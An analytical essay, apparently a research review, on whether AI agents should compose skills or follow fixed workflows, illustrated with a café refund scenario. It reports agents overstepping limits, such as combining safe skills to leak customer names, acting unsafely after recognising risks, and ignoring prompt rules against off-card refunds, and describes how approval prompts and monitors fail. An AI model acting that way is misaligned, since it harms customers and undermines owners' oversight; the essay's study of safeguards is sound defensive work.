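B is the cost of building the workflow and L is the cost of a failure. The workflow succeeds with probability w and the agent with probability a. Each request costs m in model fees with the agent and v with the workflow.

With Kumar and colleagues' averages, the workflow prevents eight failures per 100 requests, which saves 40 cents per request. It also saves just under one cent per request in model fees. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

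| Assumptions | Requests needed to repay $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Average gaps, $5 per failure | about 2,440 |
| Average gaps, model fees only | about 104,000 |
| Average gaps, $50 per failure | about 250 |
| FinQA gaps, $5 per failure | about 460 |
| τ-bench retail gaps, $5 per failure | never |

On τ-bench retail, the workflow saves about two cents per request in model fees but causes 20 cents' worth of extra failures, so it loses money however many requests it handles. In most of these cases, failures affect the total cost far more than model fees do. A company that compares only token bills will build too few workflows for some requests and may build the wrong ones for others.

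On these figures, building a fixed workflow for a rare request isn't worth the expense. If ten businesses a year ask to close for a week, the workflow would take 244 years to recover its cost. A wrong sales figure in an insurance claim could cost much more than $5, but even at $100 per failure, the company would need 125 requests to break even, which would take more than 12 years.

Maintenance raises the threshold. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break an existing agent workflow, and one team kept old models running for that reason. If maintenance costs $300 a year, the workflow has to handle about 730 requests a year to cover that cost before it starts to repay the $1,000.

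Better models may also reduce the benefit of a fixed workflow. If the workflow led by only one point, it would need about 16,800 requests to break even at $5 per failure. But workflows may get cheaper to build. If the company could write, check and test one for $50, the workflow would need only about 120 requests to break even with the average gaps.

### Having a model write the workflow

Kumar and colleagues tried to automate the building in two ways. The first starts from recorded runs:

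1. A coding model reads descriptions of the tools, examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and traces of successful runs.
2. It writes several candidate programs, and the system runs each on the training examples.
3. The system keeps the best program and shows the model which examples it failed. The model then writes new candidates.
4. In use, the program can return nothing if it can't handle a request, and a single model call takes over.

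The second method edits one workflow repeatedly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the code and a sample of failed cases, then proposes a change. The system keeps the change if accuracy on the training examples rises, or if training accuracy stays the same and accuracy on separate evaluation examples rises.

Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on eight of their tasks. The hand-written workflows averaged 55%. Workflows written from traces and using the same tools averaged 67%, and those made by repeatedly editing a model-written draft averaged 69%. When the system also learned the tools from traces, the average reached 76%.

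The editing results are probably too high, because Kumar and colleagues report whichever version scored best on the evaluation examples. The averages also include three tasks on which both methods found programs that bypassed the toolkit and made no model calls. These programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, extracted details from the text by pattern matching and then searched for a solution. Judging by the cost figures, these tasks were trip planning, meeting planning and checking basketball teams' contracts. On trip planning, accuracy rose from 21% to 100%. On the other five tasks, the combination that averaged 76% overall scored 67%, only about four points more than the hand-written workflows.

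Most of the shortcuts also worked on new examples, and a program that plans every trip correctly is a success. But café owners' messages don't follow a template the way benchmark questions tend to. A learned refund workflow might copy booking numbers and amounts from the owner's message and never call `find_bookings`. It would pass every test in which the message was accurate, but pay the wrong amount when the owner mistyped a price. A program hundreds of steps long is also hard to review, so the company would lose one of the main benefits of a fixed workflow. Kumar and colleagues leave auditing learned workflows to future research. The payments company could at least record which tools each candidate workflow calls and reject any that skip a required one.

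### The case for composing and the case for fixing

Dorsey and Botha base their plan for Block on two claims: a company can't design a product for every customer's situation, and software might be able to fit each situation by combining existing capabilities. The break-even figures support the first of these claims.

The other main reason to combine skills is that the agent can adapt. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DyFlow*, argue that fixed systems usually stop or pass the error on when a step fails, because they can't revise the plan. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, make a similar point about customer service, where people correct what they said earlier or complete only part of a process. These researchers, from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, add that staff who can't program can change an agent's behaviour by editing its instructions.

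Some results in *WorkflowOps* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a single workflow also copes poorly with varied requests. On a mixture of programming, mathematics and reading questions, three systems that searched for one workflow and reused it for every question scored between 40.0% and 69.4%. MetaAgent, which builds a new workflow for each question, scored 75.1%. But on a harder mixture, one of the single-workflow systems scored 72.9% in an incomplete set of runs, while MetaAgent scored 61.8%. A sensible company would also write separate workflows for programming and reading instead of using one for both.

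A fixed workflow makes the most sense when the same process runs many times. Borman and colleagues accept that a specialised workflow takes more effort at the start and isn't worth it for a demonstration, but they argue that repeated use justifies the effort because the output is consistent and debugging is easier. A fixed workflow is also easier to test. One with five yes-or-no branches has at most 32 combinations of conditions, and the payments company could run them all in a dummy account before the first customer uses it. The company can't do this for a sequence that an agent puts together only when a request arrives.

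Costs are more predictable too. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a loop with learned tools cost $68.40 per 100 basketball questions. A fixed workflow with learned tools cost $1.44 and scored slightly higher. They also mention badly planned loop experiments that cost hundreds of dollars.

A cloud provider can save more money if it knows the steps in advance. Cloud platforms usually handle model calls as if they were unrelated, according to *Murakkab* (Chaudhry, Choukse and colleagues, 2026). In the system the paper describes, the developer declares the tasks and how they depend on each other, and the platform chooses the models and hardware. This cut costs by a factor of up to 4.3 compared with the popular framework LangGraph, while meeting the same targets for quality and speed. That figure is the best case, and several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a cloud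 platform. They also tested a coding system that decides its structure for each request, so a developer doesn't have to fix every step to benefit from this planning.

### Routing common requests to workflows

A company can use both approaches by putting a router in front of them. The router, usually a model call, sends each request to the workflow that fits it, or to the agent if none does. Kumar and colleagues used a router inside their τ-bench workflow to choose between variants for different customer requests.

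Suppose the payments company gets 1,000 requests, of which 900 match a workflow and 100 are rare. If the workflows succeed 64% of the time and the agent 56%, the agent alone would complete 560 requests, and a perfect router would raise that to 632. If the router instead sends 5% of the common requests to the agent and 20% of the rare ones to a workflow that can't handle them, the total would be about 617. That is still more than the agent alone would complete, but successes among the rare requests would fall from 56 to 45, so customers with unusual problems would get worse service. The agent would probably succeed less often on rare requests than on common ones, so these numbers are optimistic.

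The flood message is easy to misroute because it begins with refunds. If the router picks the workflow for a single refund, that workflow might pay one customer and report success, so it needs a way to decline. In Kumar and colleagues' learned programs, returning nothing hands the request to a model, but returning a wrong answer does not. They applied the same rule when they replaced individual pseudo-tools with ordinary code, and kept the code only if it rarely gave wrong answers on held-out test examples. Code written by Claude Opus 4.6 passed these checks for 12 pseudo-tools across 7 of 13 benchmarks.

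A refund workflow could reasonably test whether the message asks for anything besides one refund. It should run this test before it moves any money, because an agent that takes over a half-finished job has to work out which refunds have already gone through.

### Fixing some of the steps

The insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' study combines fixed outer steps with free inner ones. For a business that has to close, the payments company could fix the following order and leave the details to the assistant:

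1. Collect the bookings, the sales figures and any notes, without changing anything.
2. Work out what the owner needs and list the proposed actions.
3. Make the payments in code, up to a set limit.
4. Compare the total paid with the customers' original payments.
5. Send the messages and the report.

This would put the sales report before the refunds even if nobody had planned for a flood. The same outline could serve a burst pipe or a family emergency, so the company could spread the cost of building it over many more requests. It would still be wrong for some requests, such as a report of the takings after refunds, which would need a different order. The assistant should be able to tell the owner when the outline doesn't fit.

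The opposite arrangement, with an agent choosing among fixed pieces, is what a saved skill such as `refund_bookings` provides.

Fixed steps are reliable only if software enforces them. Borman and colleagues' system reads a process drawn in Business Process Model and Notation, a standard for diagrams of office procedures, and builds a ReAct agent from it. The system turns each task in the diagram into a tool, which it tests and repairs. The agent gets the order of the steps as instructions in its prompt.

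They compared these agents with ones that two general coding assistants, Cline and Roo, built from the same diagrams. The ten processes ranged from a weather forecast with 9 elements to online order handling with 52. Agents from the specialised system made exactly the prescribed calls in 57.7% of runs, compared with 48.6% for Cline's agents and 38.1% for Roo's. The specialised system used about 55,000 tokens to build an agent, while Cline used over a million and Roo about 1.5 million.

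The researchers designed the ten processes themselves, and each had one correct path for any given input. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could have followed that path every time. They chose a loop for its flexibility, but nothing in their tests required it. Even the best agents departed from a known procedure in over 40% of runs, most often by leaving out a call. If the order of two steps matters, as it does for `sales_report` and `refund`, the payments company shouldn't rely on a sentence in the prompt to enforce it.

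### Using past workflows as a guide

Past workflows can also guide a new one without fixing it. WorkflowOps splits a request into three to seven parts, assigns each to one of a pool of specialised agents and builds a new workflow. It uses a table of how often one agent has followed another in successful workflows:

P(i, j) = number of times j came directly after i / number of times anything came directly after i

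If `refund` had followed `find_bookings` in 30 of 40 past cases, the entry for that pair would be 0.75. When the entry is at least 0.3, the system may add a link that passes the first agent's output to the second, unless the link would conflict with the order the task requires. If the pool still has a gap, the system creates a new agent.

With GPT-5 as the model, WorkflowOps solved 89.0% of the mixed questions, compared with 75.1% for MetaAgent. Removing its table of past workflows lowered the score to 84.0%, so the table accounts for only part of the lead. Replacing the method that matches agents to parts of the task with a simpler word comparison lowered the score to 76.0%. The system was slow, taking a median of about ten minutes per question.

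Cheng and colleagues filled the first version of the table from about 65 artificial workflows and tested the system only on programming, mathematics and question answering. In the flood example, even a table built from real workflows might mislead. Most businesses run `sales_report` at the end of the month, after that month's refunds, so the table would favour running the report last, but the insurer needs the report before the refunds. The table records only which step usually comes next, and a request may be rare because the usual order is wrong for it.

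### Changing the workflow during a run

DyFlow plans a few steps at a time. One model, the designer, reads a summary of the work so far, chooses the next subgoal and writes a small workflow for it. Another model, the executor, carries it out and stores the results. The designer then reads a new summary and decides whether to continue, revise an earlier step or stop. For the café, the first workflow could collect the bookings and the report, and the second could depend on what is in the notes.

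In one of the paper's examples, a geometry problem has two possible triangles. A model reasoning straight through considered only one and got the wrong answer. DyFlow calculated each case separately, then reviewed and corrected the results before answering.

Wang, Xu and colleagues made the designer by training Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, on successful plans and then on its own successes and failures. Phi-4 without this training served as the executor. The table compares DyFlow with MaAS, the best rival on average, and with a version of DyFlow that had to plan the whole task all at once.

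| Test | MaAS | DyFlow, planning once | DyFlow, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 13.4% | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| Medical questions | 69.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Mathematics | 73.6% | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| Logic | 44.0% | 40.0% | 48.7% |
| Programming | 88.4% | 89.6% | 92.1% |
| Average | 57.7% | 56.5% | 61.5% |

Replanning improved every score, by an average of five points, and without it DyFlow did slightly worse than MaAS. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the designer was trained to plan in stages but was then tested on planning everything at once. On the mathematics test, DyFlow used about 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as rival workflow systems.

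The paper includes a proof that the best possible DyFlow designer does at least as well as the best fixed workflow. The same reasoning shows that a step-by-step agent can match a plan written in advance. But real designers fall short of the best possible one, and Kumar and colleagues' loops often did worse than a workflow they could in principle have followed.

DyFlow's tests also used no outside tools or databases, so a bad step led only to some extra computation. In the flood request, the designer could safely replan after reading the bookings, but if it replanned after the refunds, it would have to work around payments already made.

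## Can safe skills add up to an unsafe sequence?

Unlike a fixed workflow, which can use only the steps its designers put in it, an agent that composes its own sequence can combine any of its skills, including in ways that nobody at the payments company has considered. In the café's library, `find_bookings` reads customers' names and payments, and `email_file` sends a file to any address. Neither skill can do the other's job, so a reviewer who examined each alone could reasonably approve both. But an agent that has both can send customer data to someone outside the company.

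An unsafe sequence can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the insurer asks for evidence of the cancelled bookings, and the owner forwards the message to the assistant. The quickest way to help is to save the booking records as a file and email it. If the assistant does this, the insurer receives the names of 40 customers, though it needed only dates and amounts. Every call succeeds, and the owner may be quite happy with the result.

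### A proof with three capabilities

The main theorem of Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* is that this can happen even if the checks on each part are perfect. It relies on the closure cl(A), which is everything a system can reach from a starting set of capabilities A. If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when its closure contains none of them:

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. One example is enough to prove this. Spera's example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), which produces f only when u₁ and u₂ are both present. The only forbidden outcome is f. For the café, u₁ could be access to customer records, u₂ the ability to send files outside, and f customer data reaching an outsider.

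1. Let A = {u₁}. The rule also needs u₂, so it can't fire. The closure is {u₁}, and A is safe.
2. Let B = {u₂}. The rule also needs u₁, so the closure is {u₂}, and B is safe.
3. The union is {u₁, u₂}. Now the rule fires and the closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, so the union is unsafe.

The proof depends on a rule with two inputs. If every rule needed only one input, anything A and B could reach together would trace back step by step to a single starting capability. That capability would belong to A or B, so one of them could reach the forbidden outcome alone, and checking skills one at a time would be enough.

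Spera acknowledges that the effect is not new. Logicians have long known about it, and security researchers have studied for decades how someone can combine privileges to get more access than any one of them gives. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) later translated the model into Datalog, a logical language for databases, and called the link between such rules and logic "classical". The application to AI agents is new, as are the methods for computing what a given set of capabilities can safely reach.

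Computer security also has a precedent. A system has non-interference if nothing that users with secret access do changes what other users see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two such systems can produce one without non-interference. Connecting systems does preserve some other properties, including restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990) recommended partly for that reason in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*.

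Security also depends on how systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that connecting systems without feedback preserves non-interference, as McCullough had conjectured. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that many security properties still hold when one system only passes its output to the next, but not generally when output flows back. An agent's loop has feedback because each result influences the next call. These theorems cover systems with exact formal specifications, so they don't apply directly to agents, but they suggest restricting how skills connect as well as which skills an agent has.

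Spera's evidence that the theorem matters in practice is that steps needing several inputs appeared in 42.6% of the 900 tool traces (47.4% of those from ToolBench and 36.5% of those from TaskBench). Such steps can be harmless, as emailing the sales report is, so these figures don't measure how often harm occurred. Spera plans to repeat the count on two other benchmarks with independent labels. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and according to the paper, a provisional patent covers its methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in the problem.

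### How many pairs are risky?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for risky pairs of skills in ClawHub, a public registry. Their measurement framework, SkillReact, searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using stored credentials and sending data over a network. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. A skill passes individual inspection if it doesn't contain a forbidden combination. SkillReact flags a pair if both skills pass individually but together contain one.

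| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Skills collected | 1,520 |
| Skills that passed individual inspection | 651 |
| Possible pairs of those skills (651 × 650 / 2) | 211,575 |
| Pairs flagged | 47,075 (22.25%) |
| Share of flags upheld on human audit | 18.2% |
| Estimated pairs with a real risk | about 8,600 (4%) |

In 71.6% of the flagged pairs, one skill could read files and the other could send data out. The café's two skills would be such a pair.

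A flag means that two skills together have the ingredients for something forbidden, so the 22.25% is not a rate of harm. A flag doesn't show that anyone has installed both skills, that an agent would combine them, or that the result would hurt anyone. The figure also depends on the assumption that an agent can use all its skills in one session without barriers between them.

The program also labels many skills with capabilities they don't have, because it searches for words and code patterns. A sentence such as "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill uses credentials. Wang and colleagues compared the program's labels for 50 skills with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.03 for file reading, one of the two capabilities in the most common combination.

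Wang and colleagues corrected for some of this by auditing a sample of 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each flag, and a person then made the final decision. The person upheld 39 of the 200, including only 2 of the 20 for reading files and sending data out. Weighted by how common each combination is, the share upheld is 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Because one pair can have several flags, the estimate of 4% of pairs also assumes that a pair's flags are either all real or all false.

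A single auditor saw both models' verdicts before deciding and upheld every verdict on which they agreed. The result therefore depends heavily on the 41 flags the models disagreed on, 23 of which the auditor upheld. Rejecting all 41 would have left 8% of the sample upheld, and accepting all 41 would have left 28.5%. A second auditor who hadn't seen the verdicts could make the figure much more reliable. Even so, an estimate of several thousand risky pairs in one registry is a good reason to check combinations, because inspecting skills individually misses all such pairs by definition.

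Wang and colleagues didn't examine larger sets. The 651 skills form about 45.8 million triples, far too many for people to review. But checking triples against these ten combinations would find nothing new. Seven of the combinations need two capabilities, and each of the other three contains one of those seven, so any flagged triple would already contain a flagged pair. Triples matter when no two of the three skills are enough. Suppose `find_bookings` returned only booking numbers and a separate skill looked up the customer for each number. An agent would then need both skills and `email_file` to send the insurer a list of names.

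### Do risky pairs make agents misbehave?

Wang and colleagues ran a control to test whether the skills themselves lead an agent to do harm. They gave six models, none of them from Anthropic, the same openly harmful request and changed only the skills in the prompt.

| Skills in the prompt | Answers that complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One skill from a flagged pair | 11 or 12, depending on the skill |
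| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
| The flagged pair | 11 |

Compliance was highest without any skills, so the flagged pair can't explain why the models complied. The choice of model mattered more than the skills. In a related test with the same request, three models complied in all nine attempts and another complied fully in only one. Claude models also varied when they had real tools. Haiku 4.5 carried out the whole request every time, Opus 4.7 usually began it but never finished, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

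The control has only 18 answers per row, and the researchers judged what the models wrote because these models had no tools. Even so, it supports the idea that skills determine what an agent can do, but the model's disposition also affects whether the agent does it.

Nobody in the café example makes a harmful request. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that case by giving agents neutral requests in 150 simulated situations. One skill could find something, such as a file or a device, and another could act on it. Agents almost never caused the harmful outcome with either skill alone (0% and 1.4% on average), but they caused it in 33.6% of runs when they had both. Telling them to use both skills raised this only to 35.9%.

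Models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.5 never caused the harmful outcome, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in 91.5% of runs. A newer version wasn't necessarily safer, as GPT-5.4 caused it in 4.4% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 48.1%.

The low rates for single skills are partly a result of the design, because a run counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the same thing that the first skill had found. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a second skill increases a model's tendency to do harm. It does show that many models will connect two skills without being asked and without detecting that the result crosses a boundary. This is the problem in the café example, and a model that reliably refuses openly harmful requests could still have it.

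Xie and colleagues also found that agents can mistake advice for permission. When given unrelated context, ten models approved an average of 15.7% of risky requests. They approved 34.0% after another skill gave an assessment that sounded like approval but had no authority. Similarly, if a skill in the café's library checked a customer list for formatting errors and reported "no problems found," the assistant might treat the list as ready to send.

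### Keeping skills apart

Isolation prevents one skill's data from reaching another. Isolating every skill would solve the café's problem, but then the assistant couldn't combine them. For example, `email_file` needs the report from `sales_report`. The company therefore has to decide which connections to allow. It could let `email_file` accept files from `sales_report` but not from `find_bookings`.

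Splitting the skills between two agents wouldn't by itself make the combination safe. Spera extends the theorem to show that a group of agents is unsafe whenever its members' combined capabilities include an unsafe set. This assumes that the agents share everything. If the agent with the customer records could pass only daily totals to the agent that sends email, the email agent wouldn't receive the names. But if it could pass any file, separating the agents would help very little.

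### Checking the set at installation

Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever someone installs a skill:

1. List all the capabilities of the skills already installed.
2. Add the new skill's capabilities.
3. Find any forbidden combinations that the enlarged set completes and the old set didn't.
4. Block the installation if any of these is critical, warn the user if there are only less serious ones, and otherwise allow it.

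A second mode lists the individual pairs responsible, with the evidence for each. Both modes take less than a millisecond, even with all 1,520 skills installed. Because step 2 pools the capabilities of the whole set, the check doesn't need to go through millions of triples.

False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. Suppose a third of skills can only read data, a third can only send it, and a third can do neither. Then 22% of pairs can both read and send data, which is about the rate in ClawHub. A random set of six skills would have both abilities 83% of the time. Most users would soon see a warning, and if the audit is right, most warnings would be false. People tend to click through warnings that are usually false.

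Step 3 reduces the number of warnings. But once the payments company has accepted the combination of reading data and sending it out, the first mode gives no warning when someone adds another skill that sends data to a different place. The list of pairs would show the new skill, so the company should review that list too. It should also run the check on skills that agents write themselves, since nobody installs those from a registry.

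A more precise check could compute Spera's closure, with rules that distinguish customer records from other files. If the closure contains a forbidden outcome, a program can find the skills responsible by removing one at a time and recomputing the closure. Spera describes a closely related task, recognising an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member, as coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method is unlikely to exist. That appears to be a mistake, because the task needs only one closure for the full set and one more for each member, and each closure is quick to compute. Listing every such set in advance is harder, because there can be exponentially many, but the company doesn't need that list to check its six skills.

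### Narrowing what each skill can do

In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, because starting with fewer capabilities can never let a system reach more. This supports giving an agent only the skills it needs for each request. But in a real library, taking away a skill that removes names from files could make a disclosure more likely. Spera's rules can't represent this because they don't let one capability prevent another.

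The flood request needs all six skills, so the company can't solve the problem by removing one, but it could give each skill less access. `find_bookings` could return booking numbers, dates and amounts without names, and `message_customer` could look up the customer from the booking number without showing the details to the assistant. The assistant could still make every refund, send every message and give the insurer its evidence, but it wouldn't have a list of names to disclose. The company would also have to deal with the notes on bookings, because staff may have typed names into them.

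I think this is the best remedy for the café because it doesn't require the agent to recognise the danger. But it also rules out some legitimate requests, since the assistant couldn't produce a customer list for an owner who wanted to share it with a delivery company, even if the customers had agreed. Every such restriction reduces the flexibility that makes composition useful for rare requests, so the company should first restrict data that would do serious harm in the wrong hands.

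### Relying on the model's judgement

Even without restrictions, a model could in principle avoid the café's disclosure by reading the insurer's message and noticing that the insurer hadn't asked for names. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents notice and avoid danger in 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. It paired each skill with a harmless request, ran the agent in a sandbox, and warned the agent that skills might contain risks the user didn't know about.

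All 15 pairings of a model with a harness acted unsafely in some cases, from 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. The average rate of unsafe actions was 22.0% for plainly malicious skills and 35.6% for skills whose risk depended on what the user had authorised.

Agents sometimes acted unsafely even after recognising a risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely in 26.6% of cases, and in nearly a third of those it had recognised the danger but went ahead or warned the user too late. A warning in a log therefore doesn't prove that the agent acted on it.

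Liu and colleagues then wrote a guard skill with instructions for spotting risks. They either made it available for the agent to open or loaded it before the agent started. The table shows how often four models acted unsafely.

| Model | No guard skill | Guard skill available | Guard skill loaded in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.2% | 35.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 43.0% | 22.4% |
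| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.4% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.3% | 29.7% | 14.5% |

Making the guard skill available helped only a little, because an agent has to suspect a problem before it will look for advice. Loading the skill in advance helped much more, but agents then treated 22.5% of 40 harmless skills as dangerous, compared with 1.9% when the guard was optional. The improvement may also be smaller outside the benchmark, because the researchers based the guard skill on the same risk categories that the benchmark tests.

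*OpenSkillRisk* gives agents one risky skill at a time, so there is something suspicious in its instructions or code for them to find. The instructions for `find_bookings` and `email_file` contain nothing suspicious. The assistant had permission to read the file and to use the skill that sent it, so to protect the café's customers it would have to realise that the file contained more than the insurer needed.

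## How can people oversee a sequence that nobody wrote in advance?

The payments company can test a fixed workflow before any customer uses it, but a composed sequence first exists when the agent runs it. Approving each skill in advance isn't enough, because safe skills can add up to an unsafe sequence. A person can still approve a plan before the run, approve calls during it or examine the trace afterwards, and software can enforce limits that apply to any sequence.

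### Approving a plan

An owner who approved a plan before the assistant had read the bookings would be agreeing to an unknown sum. The assistant should therefore run the skills that only read data first, then ask the owner to approve the steps that change something:

| Proposed step | Details | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 39 bookings | £1,755 in total, largest refund £90, each to the original card | Only by charging the customers again |
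| Hold back 1 booking | A note says the owner repaid it in cash | Yes |
| Pause deliveries | Hill Dairy, from tomorrow | Yes |
| Message 39 customers | "We have refunded your booking." | No |
| Email the insurer | One file with daily takings before refunds, no customer names | No |

These five rows cover 80 calls. The owner can easily check some things that software can't, such as whether Hill Dairy is the right supplier and whether £1,755 is a plausible total for the week. The owner would also see in the last row any plan to send the insurer the full booking records.

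The harness should fill in the amounts, recipients and file contents from the calls the assistant proposes. If the assistant writes these details itself, the owner approves a description that may not match the calls.

People seem to read plans. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they would catch a harmful step.

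### Keeping the agent to the plan

Approval achieves little if the agent can then do something else. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google that turns each request into a rule the harness can enforce. Before the agent starts, a separate model call writes the rule from the request and the tools' documentation. That model call receives no emails or web pages, so an attacker can't use those to influence the rule. The harness then checks every tool call the agent proposes against the rule and the results so far.

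In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include `send_money`, and the agent could then pay any amount to anyone. Sapien's rule makes the agent read the transaction history first and lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear there.

Part of a rule for the café could look like this:

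```
sales_report . find_bookings@found . refund(number=PREDICATE(in_found))*
```

A dot means "then", `@found` stores the result under that name, and the asterisk allows any number of repetitions. The agent must run the report before making any refund. `in_found` is a short program that checks whether the booking number is in the stored result. This version would still let the agent refund one booking twice, so the payment system also needs its unique keys.

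When a call breaks the rule, the harness refuses it and tells the agent which check failed. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing tasks, the agent recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. It recovered less often on AgentDojo, which has shorter tasks. An allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals there, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Some of the refused calls were legitimate. In one case, the rule required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

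Sapien sends refusals back to the agent so users don't have to deal with them. The café could sensibly treat departures differently depending on their consequences. If a refund times out, the harness can let the assistant retry it with the same key. If a customer's card account is closed and the assistant tries to pay into another account, the owner should see the new recipient first.

No person checks the rules that Sapien writes, and a vague request produces a loose rule. If the owner writes "pause the supplier" and has three suppliers, the rule may allow pausing any of them. The company could instead derive the rule from the owner's approved plan, which names Hill Dairy. Tiffany and colleagues didn't test this, but it would connect the owner's decision to what the harness enforces.

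### Approving single calls

Many agents ask for permission as they go. With one prompt per call, the flood request would produce 84 prompts. Most systems in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for at most 10 steps between interventions, and even at that limit the request would be interrupted eight times.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the café's assistant proposed a wrong refund at call 60, the owner would be in the same position as the testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session.

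Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check by a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A café owner would have more reason to be careful, but a wrong refund is much harder to spot than a dangerous command. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that asking people for approval every few steps isn't safe, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

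A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

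Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be true of programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But a program can make all 40 refunds before the café owner has read the first line of its output, and stopping it doesn't recall messages it has already sent.

People are also less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. Among customers who call Anthropic's models from their own software, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. One explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

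The same study estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as an example. By that standard, at least 41 of the café's 84 calls are irreversible (the 40 messages and the email to the insurer). The harness could group the calls and ask the owner for approval three times, once each before the refunds, the messages and the email. Each prompt should show the total, the recipients or the text, and any difference from the approved plan.

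### Rules for every sequence

Some limits should apply whatever the request is and whatever the owner approves. The simplest are permissions for each skill. For example, `refund` could pay only the card the customer used, and never more than the original amount. These limits belong in the harness, where the agent can't change them by rewriting a skill. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) separate skills from safety limits in the same way for robots, so one set of skills can run under different limits. They tested this mainly in simulation.

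Limits on single calls aren't enough for long sequences. If refunds are capped at £100 each, an assistant that refunds the wrong month could still pay £100 to each of 400 customers, so the harness also needs a limit on the total for the run. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that developers supply with agents check the call the agent is about to make and, at most, a marker set earlier in the session.

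A rule can also cover the order of calls. Suppose the company wants to forbid external email after the agent has read customer data. If c₁, c₂, … are the calls in the trace, the rule is:

for all i < j: reads_customer_data(cᵢ) → not sends_external_email(cⱼ)

Before each call, the harness adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the rule still holds. This would stop the assistant from sending booking records to the insurer. But a rule about order alone is too crude here, because it would also stop the assistant from sending the sales report now that it has run `find_bookings`. The assistant could email the report first, but then it would take that irreversible step before checking everything else.

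Rules that require one step before another often work better. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Under one rule, the agent can read an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Another allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. If the model proposes a call that would break a rule, Agent-C makes it produce a different call.

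The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Tasks and model | Runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Shop, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
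| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Enforcing the rules raised success slightly in every case. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks before a call can raise success, because they prevent wrong changes to a database that the agent couldn't repair later. The 100% figures are to be expected, since the system refuses any call that would break a rule. They show that the enforcement works, but not that the rules cover everything that could go wrong.

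The same study shows why a sentence in the prompt isn't a substitute. When a simulated customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it even though its instructions forbade this. Across 17 shop tasks designed to provoke such violations, the model carried out the harmful action in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

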